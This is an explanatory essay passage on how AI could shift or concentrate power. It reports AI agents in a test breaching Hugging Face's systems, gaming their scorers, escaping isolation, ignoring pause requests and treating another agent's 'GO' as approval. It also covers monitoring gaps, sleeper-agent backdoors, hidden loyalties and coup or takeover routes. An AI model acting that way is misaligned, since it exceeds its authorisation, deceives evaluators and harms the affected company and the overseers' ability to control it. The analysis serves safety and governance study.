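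*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, describes a similar gap in its own design. The design monitors individual agents and interactions between pairs, but it cannot detect when a larger part of the network is turning into a general intelligence. Even if each agent follows its rules, the group may behave unacceptably once agents delegate work and combine their abilities.

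Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade with each other inside controlled virtual economies, where people could audit the transactions and track the agents' reputations. They think the patchwork hypothesis is a possibility that deserves more attention, but they don't claim that such a group exists. However, an incident in July 2026 showed that large groups of agents can already act together in ways nobody had planned.

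### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find security flaws when a large group of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) examined how the agents had worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

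OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

While one coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the shared message board. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true proportion could be anywhere from about a sixth to almost half.

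These figures count assignments, so they do not measure how much of the result the coordinator caused. Many agents were already working on the same projects and might have carried on without the coordinator. But it may have made their separate efforts useful to each other. Someone would have to rerun the incident without the coordinator to find out how much it contributed.

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Anyone who judged those agents only by their own results would have recorded a failure, even where the experiment had helped hundreds of other agents.

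The group was not well organised. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Some declined to take part, citing ethical reasons, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because its plan could harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. The second agent had no authority to approve the plan, so a chart of who approved what would wrongly show its message as a safeguard.

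The evidence about coordination has an important weakness because Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are less open to this doubt than the accounts of why agents did things.

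### Who was responsible for the attack?

OpenAI says that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed", but people had made decisions that allowed the attack to happen, so this isn't clearly a responsibility gap. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it used elsewhere.

OpenAI also missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on the company's own technical account. In late May, one team noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating, and the company restarted its tests after repairs.

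OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. If so, the attack required both the agents' behaviour and the lack of monitoring, just as the payment required both approval and execution. The agents' part in the attack would then not reduce the company's responsibility. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns monitors that it improved after the incident, so it is weaker evidence about what the earlier ones would have caught.

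A foreseeability cap would be misleading here. Before the tests, any employee would have thought this particular attack on this company very unlikely, so the cap would have given everyone a tiny share at most. But OpenAI did not need to predict the target to know that its agents were communicating and getting past restrictions on internet access.

Also, the team that saw the activity in May was not in charge of the response in July, and those in charge did not have the team's information. Someone looking only for an individual to blame might find nobody who had both the information and the authority. OpenAI as a whole had both, so it can be responsible even if no employee's share is large.

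Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement addresses whether OpenAI wanted the attack, but not whether it should have prevented it. Wijk and colleagues could not settle whether OpenAI should have prevented it, because their investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Most of what is publicly known about the part people played in the attack therefore comes from OpenAI.

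## How does control move from people to machines?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things nobody had authorised. People can also give up control willingly, a little at a time, as when someone asks a chatbot for advice and then changes her mind.

### The weight of advice

Psychologists measure how closely people follow advice with an experiment in three stages. A participant makes a first estimate, receives advice, and gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance towards the advice that she moves:

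weight of advice = (final − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 umbrellas next month. An AI system forecasts 140, and she raises her forecast to 130. Her weight of advice is (130 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.75, so her final forecast can be written as 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 140 = 130. The same linear blend steers a robot arm when α is 0.75, except that the manager sets α herself and may not know its value.

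The formula gives odd results when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had forecast 102 and she had changed her forecast to 105, the weight would be 2.5. The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore dropped cases where the advice and the first estimate were less than five units apart, and set any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and above 1 to 1. Participants gave a weight of 0.41 to one of the AI advisers, which the paper calls personal AI, and 0.44 to a human expert.

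A second method pooled the rounds that had a single adviser and gave personal AI a weight of 0.55 (margin of error 0.36 to 0.70) and enterprise AI, a different system, a weight of 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79). These ranges are wide, so the experiment does not establish which system people trusted more. The weight for personal AI also differs by 0.14 between the two methods, which is a reason not to rely much on any exact weight.

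In other rounds, participants saw both systems' advice. Their final forecasts fitted a weighted sum, with 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on enterprise AI and 0.28 on personal AI. Someone who started at 100 and saw forecasts of 140 from enterprise AI and 120 from personal AI would end up at about 0.35 × 100 + 0.37 × 140 + 0.28 × 120 ≈ 120. If both systems ran on similar models and made the same mistakes, that person would have given 65% of the weight to what was nearly a single adviser.

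A person making a yes-or-no decision can't move part of the way toward an AI's answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rated their confidence. They then saw one or more AI predictions, with explanations, and predicted again. For decisions like this, researchers can use the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. If a participant's first answer differs from the AI's 20 times and she switches to the AI's answer in 12 of those cases, her switch fraction is 0.6.

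A high weight or switch fraction is not necessarily a mistake. The same paper separates overreliance, which is following bad advice, from underreliance, which is ignoring good advice. If the shop sells 138 umbrellas, the manager was right to move towards the AI's forecast, because doing so brought her order closer to the right number. Although the AI strongly influenced her order, it improved her control over her stock.

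People can also think highly of an AI adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Ratings of trust are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do, although some participants could have given more and others less without changing the average.

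### Approving without checking

Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, and many people who work with AI never make one. A manager who receives a finished budget from an AI agent only has to approve it. If she approves all 100 budgets she receives, she may have checked them all and found nothing wrong, or she may not have read any of them.

Her employer could estimate how often she catches errors by planting some. If 20 budgets each contained a planted error and she caught five, she would be catching about a quarter of errors of that kind. She could still reject any budget, but like the building manager with an override and no thermometer, she would often not know when to do so.

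People do not accept everything an AI system tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. It also cites a study in which people reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The first result gives only limited reassurance about approvals, because a bad argument is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a well-argued budget.

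Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, restores the missing first estimate by setting out his own ideas before he asks a model anything. He explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that he does this because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him. When going along with a recommendation is convenient, he sometimes treats that as a warning sign.

### When people keep their votes but not their judgement

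A formal weight stays the same when the person who holds it changes her mind. Suppose people have a weight of h in a decision, and each of them moves a fraction W of the way towards an AI system's advice before giving her input. Their own first judgement then has a weight of only

h × (1 − W)

If people have all the formal weight (h = 1) and W is 0.65, their own judgement has 35% of the weight in the decision. It also had 35% in the office where staff moved halfway towards the agent's suggestion, because h was 0.7 and W was 0.5.

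*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI can change people's opinions. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

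Hackenburg and colleagues gave the strongest human persuaders good reasons to try hard. They held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had three weeks' notice to prepare. The AI systems still did better than every group:

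| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead but did not close it.

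A shift of a few points can change the result of a vote. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. Suppose 20 of 100 voters support a proposal, and each of the other 80 has one of these conversations just before voting. If the persuader is an AI, about 38 of them change sides and the proposal passes with 58 votes. If the persuader is human, about 19 to 27 do and it fails. Each voter has one vote in both cases, so a power index calculated from the voting rules would be the same.

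The AI's main advantage was probably speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, persuasiveness was closely related to the number of claims made.

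Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think it had lied. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on human approval to catch an AI system's errors.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act on what they heard. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. Maier and colleagues' chatbots did not change donations, possibly because they acted as advisers, while Claude was instructed to persuade people to give.

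In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. One conversation seems unlikely to change someone's views permanently, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and people might respond differently to someone they know or can see.

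The AI systems in these experiments argued for whatever the researchers told them to, so the influence went mainly to the people who wrote the instructions. A small group could use such systems to gain power. An AI system could gain control in this way only if it argued for its own goals.

### How much research does Claude lead?

Control can also move within an organisation when AI systems take over its work. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on how much of its own research and development Claude does. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any person involved.

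At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means that a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI completes most of the task from beginning to end. In the published figures, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

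An agent can lead a task in this sense without controlling the research, because a person still decides what to ask for and can reject the result. A scientist who has an agent run an experiment, and who understands the outcome well enough to choose the next one, may have more control over the research than when she did everything herself. She has much less if she approves the agent's work without reading it and asks the agent what to do next. The index rates both cases as AL4 as long as she is nominally supervising.

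An AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing less. Suppose a laboratory's staff lead 100 tasks a month, and Claude makes it easy to add 35 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although the staff lead as many as before. Counting hours or computing power instead of tasks would give a different percentage.

The figures come from Anthropic. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to judge AI-generated work is risky. If the rater overestimates how much of a task Claude did, the index will be too high. The increase is so large that rating errors are unlikely to account for all of it, unless the errors changed over the same six months.

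METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to measure AI's effect on its research. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and warned that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated it completely. These criticisms concern a different measure, but the warning is a reason to pay attention to AL4 as well as AL5. Anthropic has since said it will give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, as Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

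The same publication shows that people can check little of this work. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent took it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week, and passed around 50 of the most serious to people.

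Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two records in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. This system sends human reviewers about one in every one or two million of those records. People set up the monitors and can change them, but what they learn about the agents from week to week depends on which records an automatic system selects.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

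Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that similar changes across a whole society could end with humanity permanently losing its influence over its future, which they call an existential catastrophe. Their argument does not require a sudden breakthrough or an AI system that aims to take over.

Economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without human work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to take part. If AI can do the work instead, these systems depend less on people, and the argument is that people's deliberate influence then weakens too.

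Companies make things for people because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from wages. Suppose total spending is 100 units a year, of which households spend 80. Automation then raises the total to 400, but wages fall behind and households spend only 100. Their spending is a quarter higher than before, but their share of the total has fallen from 80% to 25%. An investor choosing between a farm and a data centre now has less reason to pick the farm.

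This would be relative disempowerment, since households would have lost influence over what the economy produces but could still buy more. If the data centres' demand for land and energy doubled the prices households pay, their 100 units would buy only what 50 did before. Households would then be worse off in absolute terms, and further price rises could leave some unable to afford necessities.

Culture currently depends on people to create ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruins its followers tends to run out of people to spread it. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and were their usual conversation partners, a harmful idea could keep spreading because it held people's attention. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI systems can shift opinions, but not that a whole culture would drift this way.

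States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Citizens can therefore pressure a government between elections by striking or refusing to follow orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers, a government could ignore this pressure. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to lose by restricting voters' choices or disregarding the result.

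The three changes could reinforce one another. Companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion, and those laws can speed up automation. The tax that kept people's share steady in an earlier example would work only if the state still wanted to collect it. People who tried to correct the economy through the state might already have lost influence there too.

### Counting the people in decisive coalitions

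In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure whether control is moving from people to machines, based on the theory of group choice. They look at decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

They suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose a committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems replace people one at a time, the membership of these coalitions changes as follows:

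| People | AI systems | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement lowers the people's share of the seats by 20 percentage points, but the effects are uneven. Replacing the first person removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. Replacing the third lets the AI systems decide without any human support.

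Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. They give no general figure, because the right minimum depends on the area. On this committee, a rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would allow at most two AI members. A stricter rule that people must be a majority of every such coalition would allow only one.

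In the model, people can lose influence in three ways. The first is giving AI systems votes. The second is removing people from the decision. If automation reduces the committee to three people, no AI system has a vote, but two people can now make a decision that used to require three. The third is agenda control, where an AI system decides which options people see.

Agenda control is the hardest to notice. Suppose an AI system picks three suppliers out of 50, and five people choose one of the three. All ten minimal coalitions still consist of people, and the people do decide among the three. But they have no say over the other 47 suppliers and may not know they exist. Counting only the votes on the final choice would show no change, so a useful measure has to include the decision about what goes on the list.

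In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This is alarming if the coalition consists of AI systems or of very few people, but it does not by itself show that people have lost control. A committee of five people that always requires unanimity, for example, has only one minimal coalition, made up of all five.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take back control. The AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complicated. As warning signs, he suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI system handles. These are simpler than the formal measures. Fewer overrides could also mean that the recommendations have improved,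 so the override rate is more informative when used alongside planted mistakes.

MIT describes an economic model that supports the concern about skills. People who get accurate answers from AI have less reason to learn for themselves, but their learning also maintains their community's shared knowledge. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI can make them worse off. If shared knowledge falls below a critical level, it may not recover. Both models describe what could happen under their assumptions, and neither estimates how close any real society is to a point of no return.

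### Objections to the argument

A critic can accept that people's share of the economy will shrink but deny that this would harm them. In the earlier growth example, people became richer even as their share shrank to almost nothing. An ordinary person today has a negligible share of the world economy but may still live well. If what matters is health, comfort and free time, people could have more of all three with much less influence.

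Defenders of the argument can reply that an ordinary person's small share is safe today partly because the institutions she depends on need people like her. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and voters. People as a whole would not have the same protection if nobody needed them.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether rights last after their holders stop being useful. Pensions are some evidence that they can, since many countries support people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and they have working relatives who expect to retire one day, so we can't infer from their case what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

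Another objection is that nobody has shown the extreme outcome to be likely. It requires four things to happen: AI replaces most human work, people's wealth fails to make up for lost wages, governments stop responding to citizens, and attempts to correct this fail. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the probability of all four would be 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

But the steps are not independent. Governments are more likely to stop responding to citizens who have already lost their economic power, so the combined probability could be well above 24%. It could also be far lower, because the 70% is only an assumption. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that disempowerment could happen, not that it probably will, and they call for more research and data. A modest probability could still justify precautions, given how much people would lose.

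*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several gradual scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. This assumption needs an explanation because AI development depends on electricity, chip factories and courts that enforce contracts. If these broke down without human oversight, progress might stop before people had lost everything. Kulveit and colleagues can answer this objection if institutions keep working efficiently but stop serving people. The objection is stronger against a scenario in which AI makes society fragile and then causes its collapse.

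A slow process also gives people time to react. An employer who sees her staff approving budgets without reading them can require them to make their own estimates first, and a government can tax AI companies while it still depends on voters. Boudreaux worries that there may be no clear moment that prompts anyone to act, because each decision to delegate can be sensible by itself. Competition also makes it harder to hold back from delegating.

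### Would superintelligence absorb power?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in his essay *Control Inversion* that people would lose control of superintelligent systems even if they built those systems to increase their own power. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, he writes that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will "more and more absorb power" instead of granting it as a tool does.

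Today's AI often acts as a tool. Boudreaux can now write apps and build simulations, which he never expected to do, and he feels his agency has grown. Aguirre claims this would reverse once a system could pursue goals by itself much better than its owner could.

He says meaningful human control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that people could not do this with a superintelligence.

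One argument is that control is a contest, and that people would probably lose whatever restrictions they started with because they would be trying to restrain something faster, more strategic and more capable than themselves. Another is that even a system with the right goals would think too fast and too complexly for people to direct it. If a system worked 50 times as fast as its overseer, it would do about a year of her work each week. She could set its general aims but could not consider most of its decisions before it acted. Finally, companies and countries that compete with each other have reasons to delegate more and to remove safeguards that slow them down.

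The first argument assumes that the system's goals conflict with those of the people in charge of it. If their goals matched, the system would have no reason to resist them. Aguirre's argument about speed is meant to apply even when the goals match, but whether it succeeds depends on how much people need to understand to stay in control. A patient can't follow every step of an operation, but she can decide whether to have it and choose another surgeon next time. Similarly, people might control a superintelligence by setting its goals and replacing it if they disliked the results.

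This would count as control only if the system still followed people when they changed their minds. If it gave them what they want today but would stop them from choosing something else, they would have good results but not control. People would also need reliable information about what the system was doing. They could use other AI systems to check it, as Anthropic already does with its agents, but those systems might share its errors or be persuaded by it. Aguirre has good reason to doubt that people could supervise a superintelligence decision by decision. The claim that no arrangement could ever control one is much stronger, and harder to establish for systems that nobody has built.

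The physicist Michael Nielsen set out a contrasting view in *ASI existential risk* (2025), before Aguirre's essay appeared. He argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than a rogue system escaping control. He thinks a system that obeyed its owner perfectly could still be disastrous because of what the owner could do with it, whereas Aguirre thinks the owner would soon lose that power. Nielsen also thinks that much alignment work, though well meant, brings catastrophic capabilities closer.

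## How could AI concentrate power in a few people?

If Nielsen is right that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could still be disastrous, a lot depends on who gives it orders. Rulers and executives have always needed many people to carry out their plans. According to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders have to persuade these people that the work is at least acceptable, because any of them could refuse, strike or talk to a journalist.

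Suppose a coup needs 500 soldiers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 obey is 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%. If machines did the soldiers' work and the plotters needed only ten people, the chance that all ten obey would be 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%. Real armies are a weaker check than this calculation suggests, because a plot can survive a few refusals and soldiers tend to do what their comrades do. 80,000 Hours points to several coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

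AI systems could also refuse, as some agents did during the attack on Hugging Face. But copies of one model tend to decide alike, so 500 copies may in effect make one decision. If developers had reliably trained the model to refuse, plotters could not find even one willing copy, and the check would be stronger than it is with human soldiers. Training the model to obey would remove the check. The people who train the model would then have much of the power that 500 soldiers once shared.

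Most people could also lose power without it becoming concentrated. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes concentration from a "power shift", in which many parties still share power but none of them is human. Gradual disempowerment could lead to either outcome.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. One is for an institution's leaders to have AI systems that are loyal to them personally. For example, a president might order military robots to surround the parliament. Robots trained to obey the president instead of the law would follow the order, whereas human soldiers might hesitate.

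Developers already train AI systems to follow the instructions of the organisations that use them, but it is conjecture that an army would give such systems enough weapons to overpower everyone else without putting safeguards in place. 80,000 Hours hopes that armies will be careful but worries that rivalry between great powers could rush them. Training the robots to follow the law would help, but they would still have to judge whether an order was legal, for example when a president claimed there was an emergency.

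The second route is a hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly serves a person or small group. If the system helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. A government might eventually buy one of these successors for its army without knowing whom it served.

Experiments have shown that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. This suggests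 that outsiders with limited access could miss a hidden loyalty that an auditor with more access would find.

However, switching behaviour when the date changes is much simpler than serving a person. A loyal system would have to recognise opportunities to help its master, avoid suspicion for years and cooperate with other systems loyal to the same person. It is conjecture that anyone could train a system to do all this without being caught.

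The third route is access to capabilities that nobody else can match. Companies already have some exclusive access, because they use some models that they have not released to the public. This advantage could become decisive, though that is a conjecture. If the leading company is six months ahead and capability doubles every four months, it is 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8 times as capable as its nearest rival. If AI systems then take over AI research and capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 2⁶ = 64 times as capable.

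With such a lead, a company might be able to hack into another country's military systems, design new weapons in secret or persuade officials to hand over power. 80,000 Hours treats these possibilities as speculative. Research might not speed up that much, there may be a low limit to how persuasive any system can be, and competitors might catch up before the company could use its lead.

A coup in one country would still not give anyone control of the world, because no single institution makes all the important decisions. The plotters would also have to trust their AI systems. If those systems had goals of their own, and the plotters had removed the people who could restrain them, the systems might end up in control instead. This risk could deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not a desperate or overconfident one.

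A group could also gain power without a coup. In an imaginary scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, economic models produced for the council predict disaster, and he drops the idea. By 2035 the company's systems draft most proposals and evaluate the options, so its executives no longer need to seize power. This is agenda control, as with the AI system that picked three suppliers out of 50.

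### Adding up squared shares

The most common measure of concentration adds up the squares of the parties' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Economists call this the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. If ten firms each have 10% of the sales, H is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one firm has 91% and nine have 1% each, H is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.83. Squaring makes the large shares count for more, so the nine small firms together add less than 0.001. A monopoly has an H of 1.

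Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal parties that would produce the same figure:

| Shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal parties |
|---|---|---|
| Ten parties with 10% each | 0.10 | 10 |
| One with 70%, thirty with 1% each | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Two with 50% each | 0.50 | 2 |
| One with 91%, nine with 1% each | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The two middle rows have almost the same index, but the parties' power could be very different. If the shares are votes and a majority decides, the party with 70% can decide alone, while the parties with 50% each have to agree. The index measures how unequal a division is, but we would need a power index to work out who can decide.

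By this measure, the world economy is not very concentrated. 80,000 Hours reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. The index H can't be larger than the largest share, because each share is multiplied by at most the largest share and the shares add up to 1. H is therefore at most 0.25 for countries and below 0.01 for companies.

Computing power for AI is more concentrated. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in their data and China about 15%. These two shares give an index of 0.75² + 0.15² ≈ 0.59, and the other countries can add no more than 0.01. Private companies' share of the performance grew from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing as of March 2025, so the true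 index could be quite different. The national shares are also based on where the machines are, and their owners may be in other countries.

An index for one kind of resource can miss dependence on another. Suppose ten AI companies have equal sales, so H is 0.10, but all of them rent their computers from one supplier. If the supplier can cut off any of them, it may have more power over the market than any of the ten, although it sells no AI. The index for the supply of computers is 1. If five companies rented from one supplier and five from another, that index would be 0.5. A regulator looking for such bottlenecks would have to calculate the index separately for chips, data centres, models and sales, and then ask how easily each buyer could switch.

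The council in the Apex scenario has the same problem. If Apex's three members vote together and the other six are independent, the index for the council's votes is (3/9)² + 6 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.19. This figure would not change if all nine members began to rely on Apex's AI advisers. It also would not reflect a hidden loyalty, in which systems that seem to belong to different institutions all serve one person.

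Power can also become concentrated within each organisation. If ten companies replace nearly all their employees with AI systems, each can keep a 10% market share while the number of people across all ten who could refuse an order falls from a million to a few dozen.

### The case for spreading control

People who agree that AI could concentrate power still disagree about whether power over superintelligence should be spread. 80,000 Hours thinks extreme concentration would probably be very harmful, partly because the people most willing to seize power may be unusually selfish or cruel. It also argues that a ruler who started with good intentions would be tempted to abandon them whenever other people's interests became inconvenient, and nobody could hold him accountable. The small group that led the Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

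AI could also make a tyranny last much longer. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's values after his death. As with gradual disempowerment, strikes would have little effect, and an uprising would have little chance against an automated army. If the regime ruled the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies either.

Even a kind ruler could make lasting mistakes. If the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their moral views permanent policy, their blind spots would have lasted too. When many people share power, some are likely to question accepted views, and others can compare the results.

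80,000 Hours accepts that life under concentrated power might be comfortable. AI could create so much wealth that ordinary people lived better than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. A ruler certain to stay in power would also have less reason to jail or torture opponents, though he might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours does not find these arguments very convincing. Even if life did turn out well, people would have no control over it, because it would depend on the ruler's continued goodwill.

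### The case for a few secure holders

In a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, the author uses the point about security to argue for concentrating power. He or she claims that most people wish others more good than harm, and that competition for power makes them behave worse. Past rulers risked being killed if they lost power, needed their subjects' labour and got poor information from frightened advisers. One Soviet party official assured Khrushchev that his region could triple its meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he severely damaged production in later years.

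According to the essay, a single ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. He would be safe, could get honest answers whenever he asked, and could be generous at almost no cost. If the economy grew to 10,000 times its present size, he could give people ten times what the world produces today by giving away 0.1% of it. The author thinks that secure power would improve people's characters over time, and puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90–99%.

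The essay puts the chance that a truly horrible person gains control at 1–10%. This is a guess, as its author more or less admits, because nobody has ever held such power and hardly anyone has studied what it would do to a person. The essay does not call concentrated power safe, and its author would rather people did not build superintelligence until they understood it better.

In a published debate about an essay, a critic argued that people have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese terribly, so his character alone can't explain the difference. The essay's author replied that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need to exploit anyone to get rich. The critic responded that the United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and that this did not protect them.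 But settlers wanted their land, so the example counts against the essay only if a future ruler would also want something that other people have, such as space or energy.

The critic also doubts that the ruler would get honest advice. Rulers have long liked advisers who agree with them, and this one could ask for an AI system that did the same. Other readers objected that comfort does not reliably make people wiser. One asked what would happen if the ruler were a three-year-old who got everything he wanted and faced difficulties only when he asked for them. The child might not grow into a good adult, and it is unclear why an adult in the same position would keep improving.

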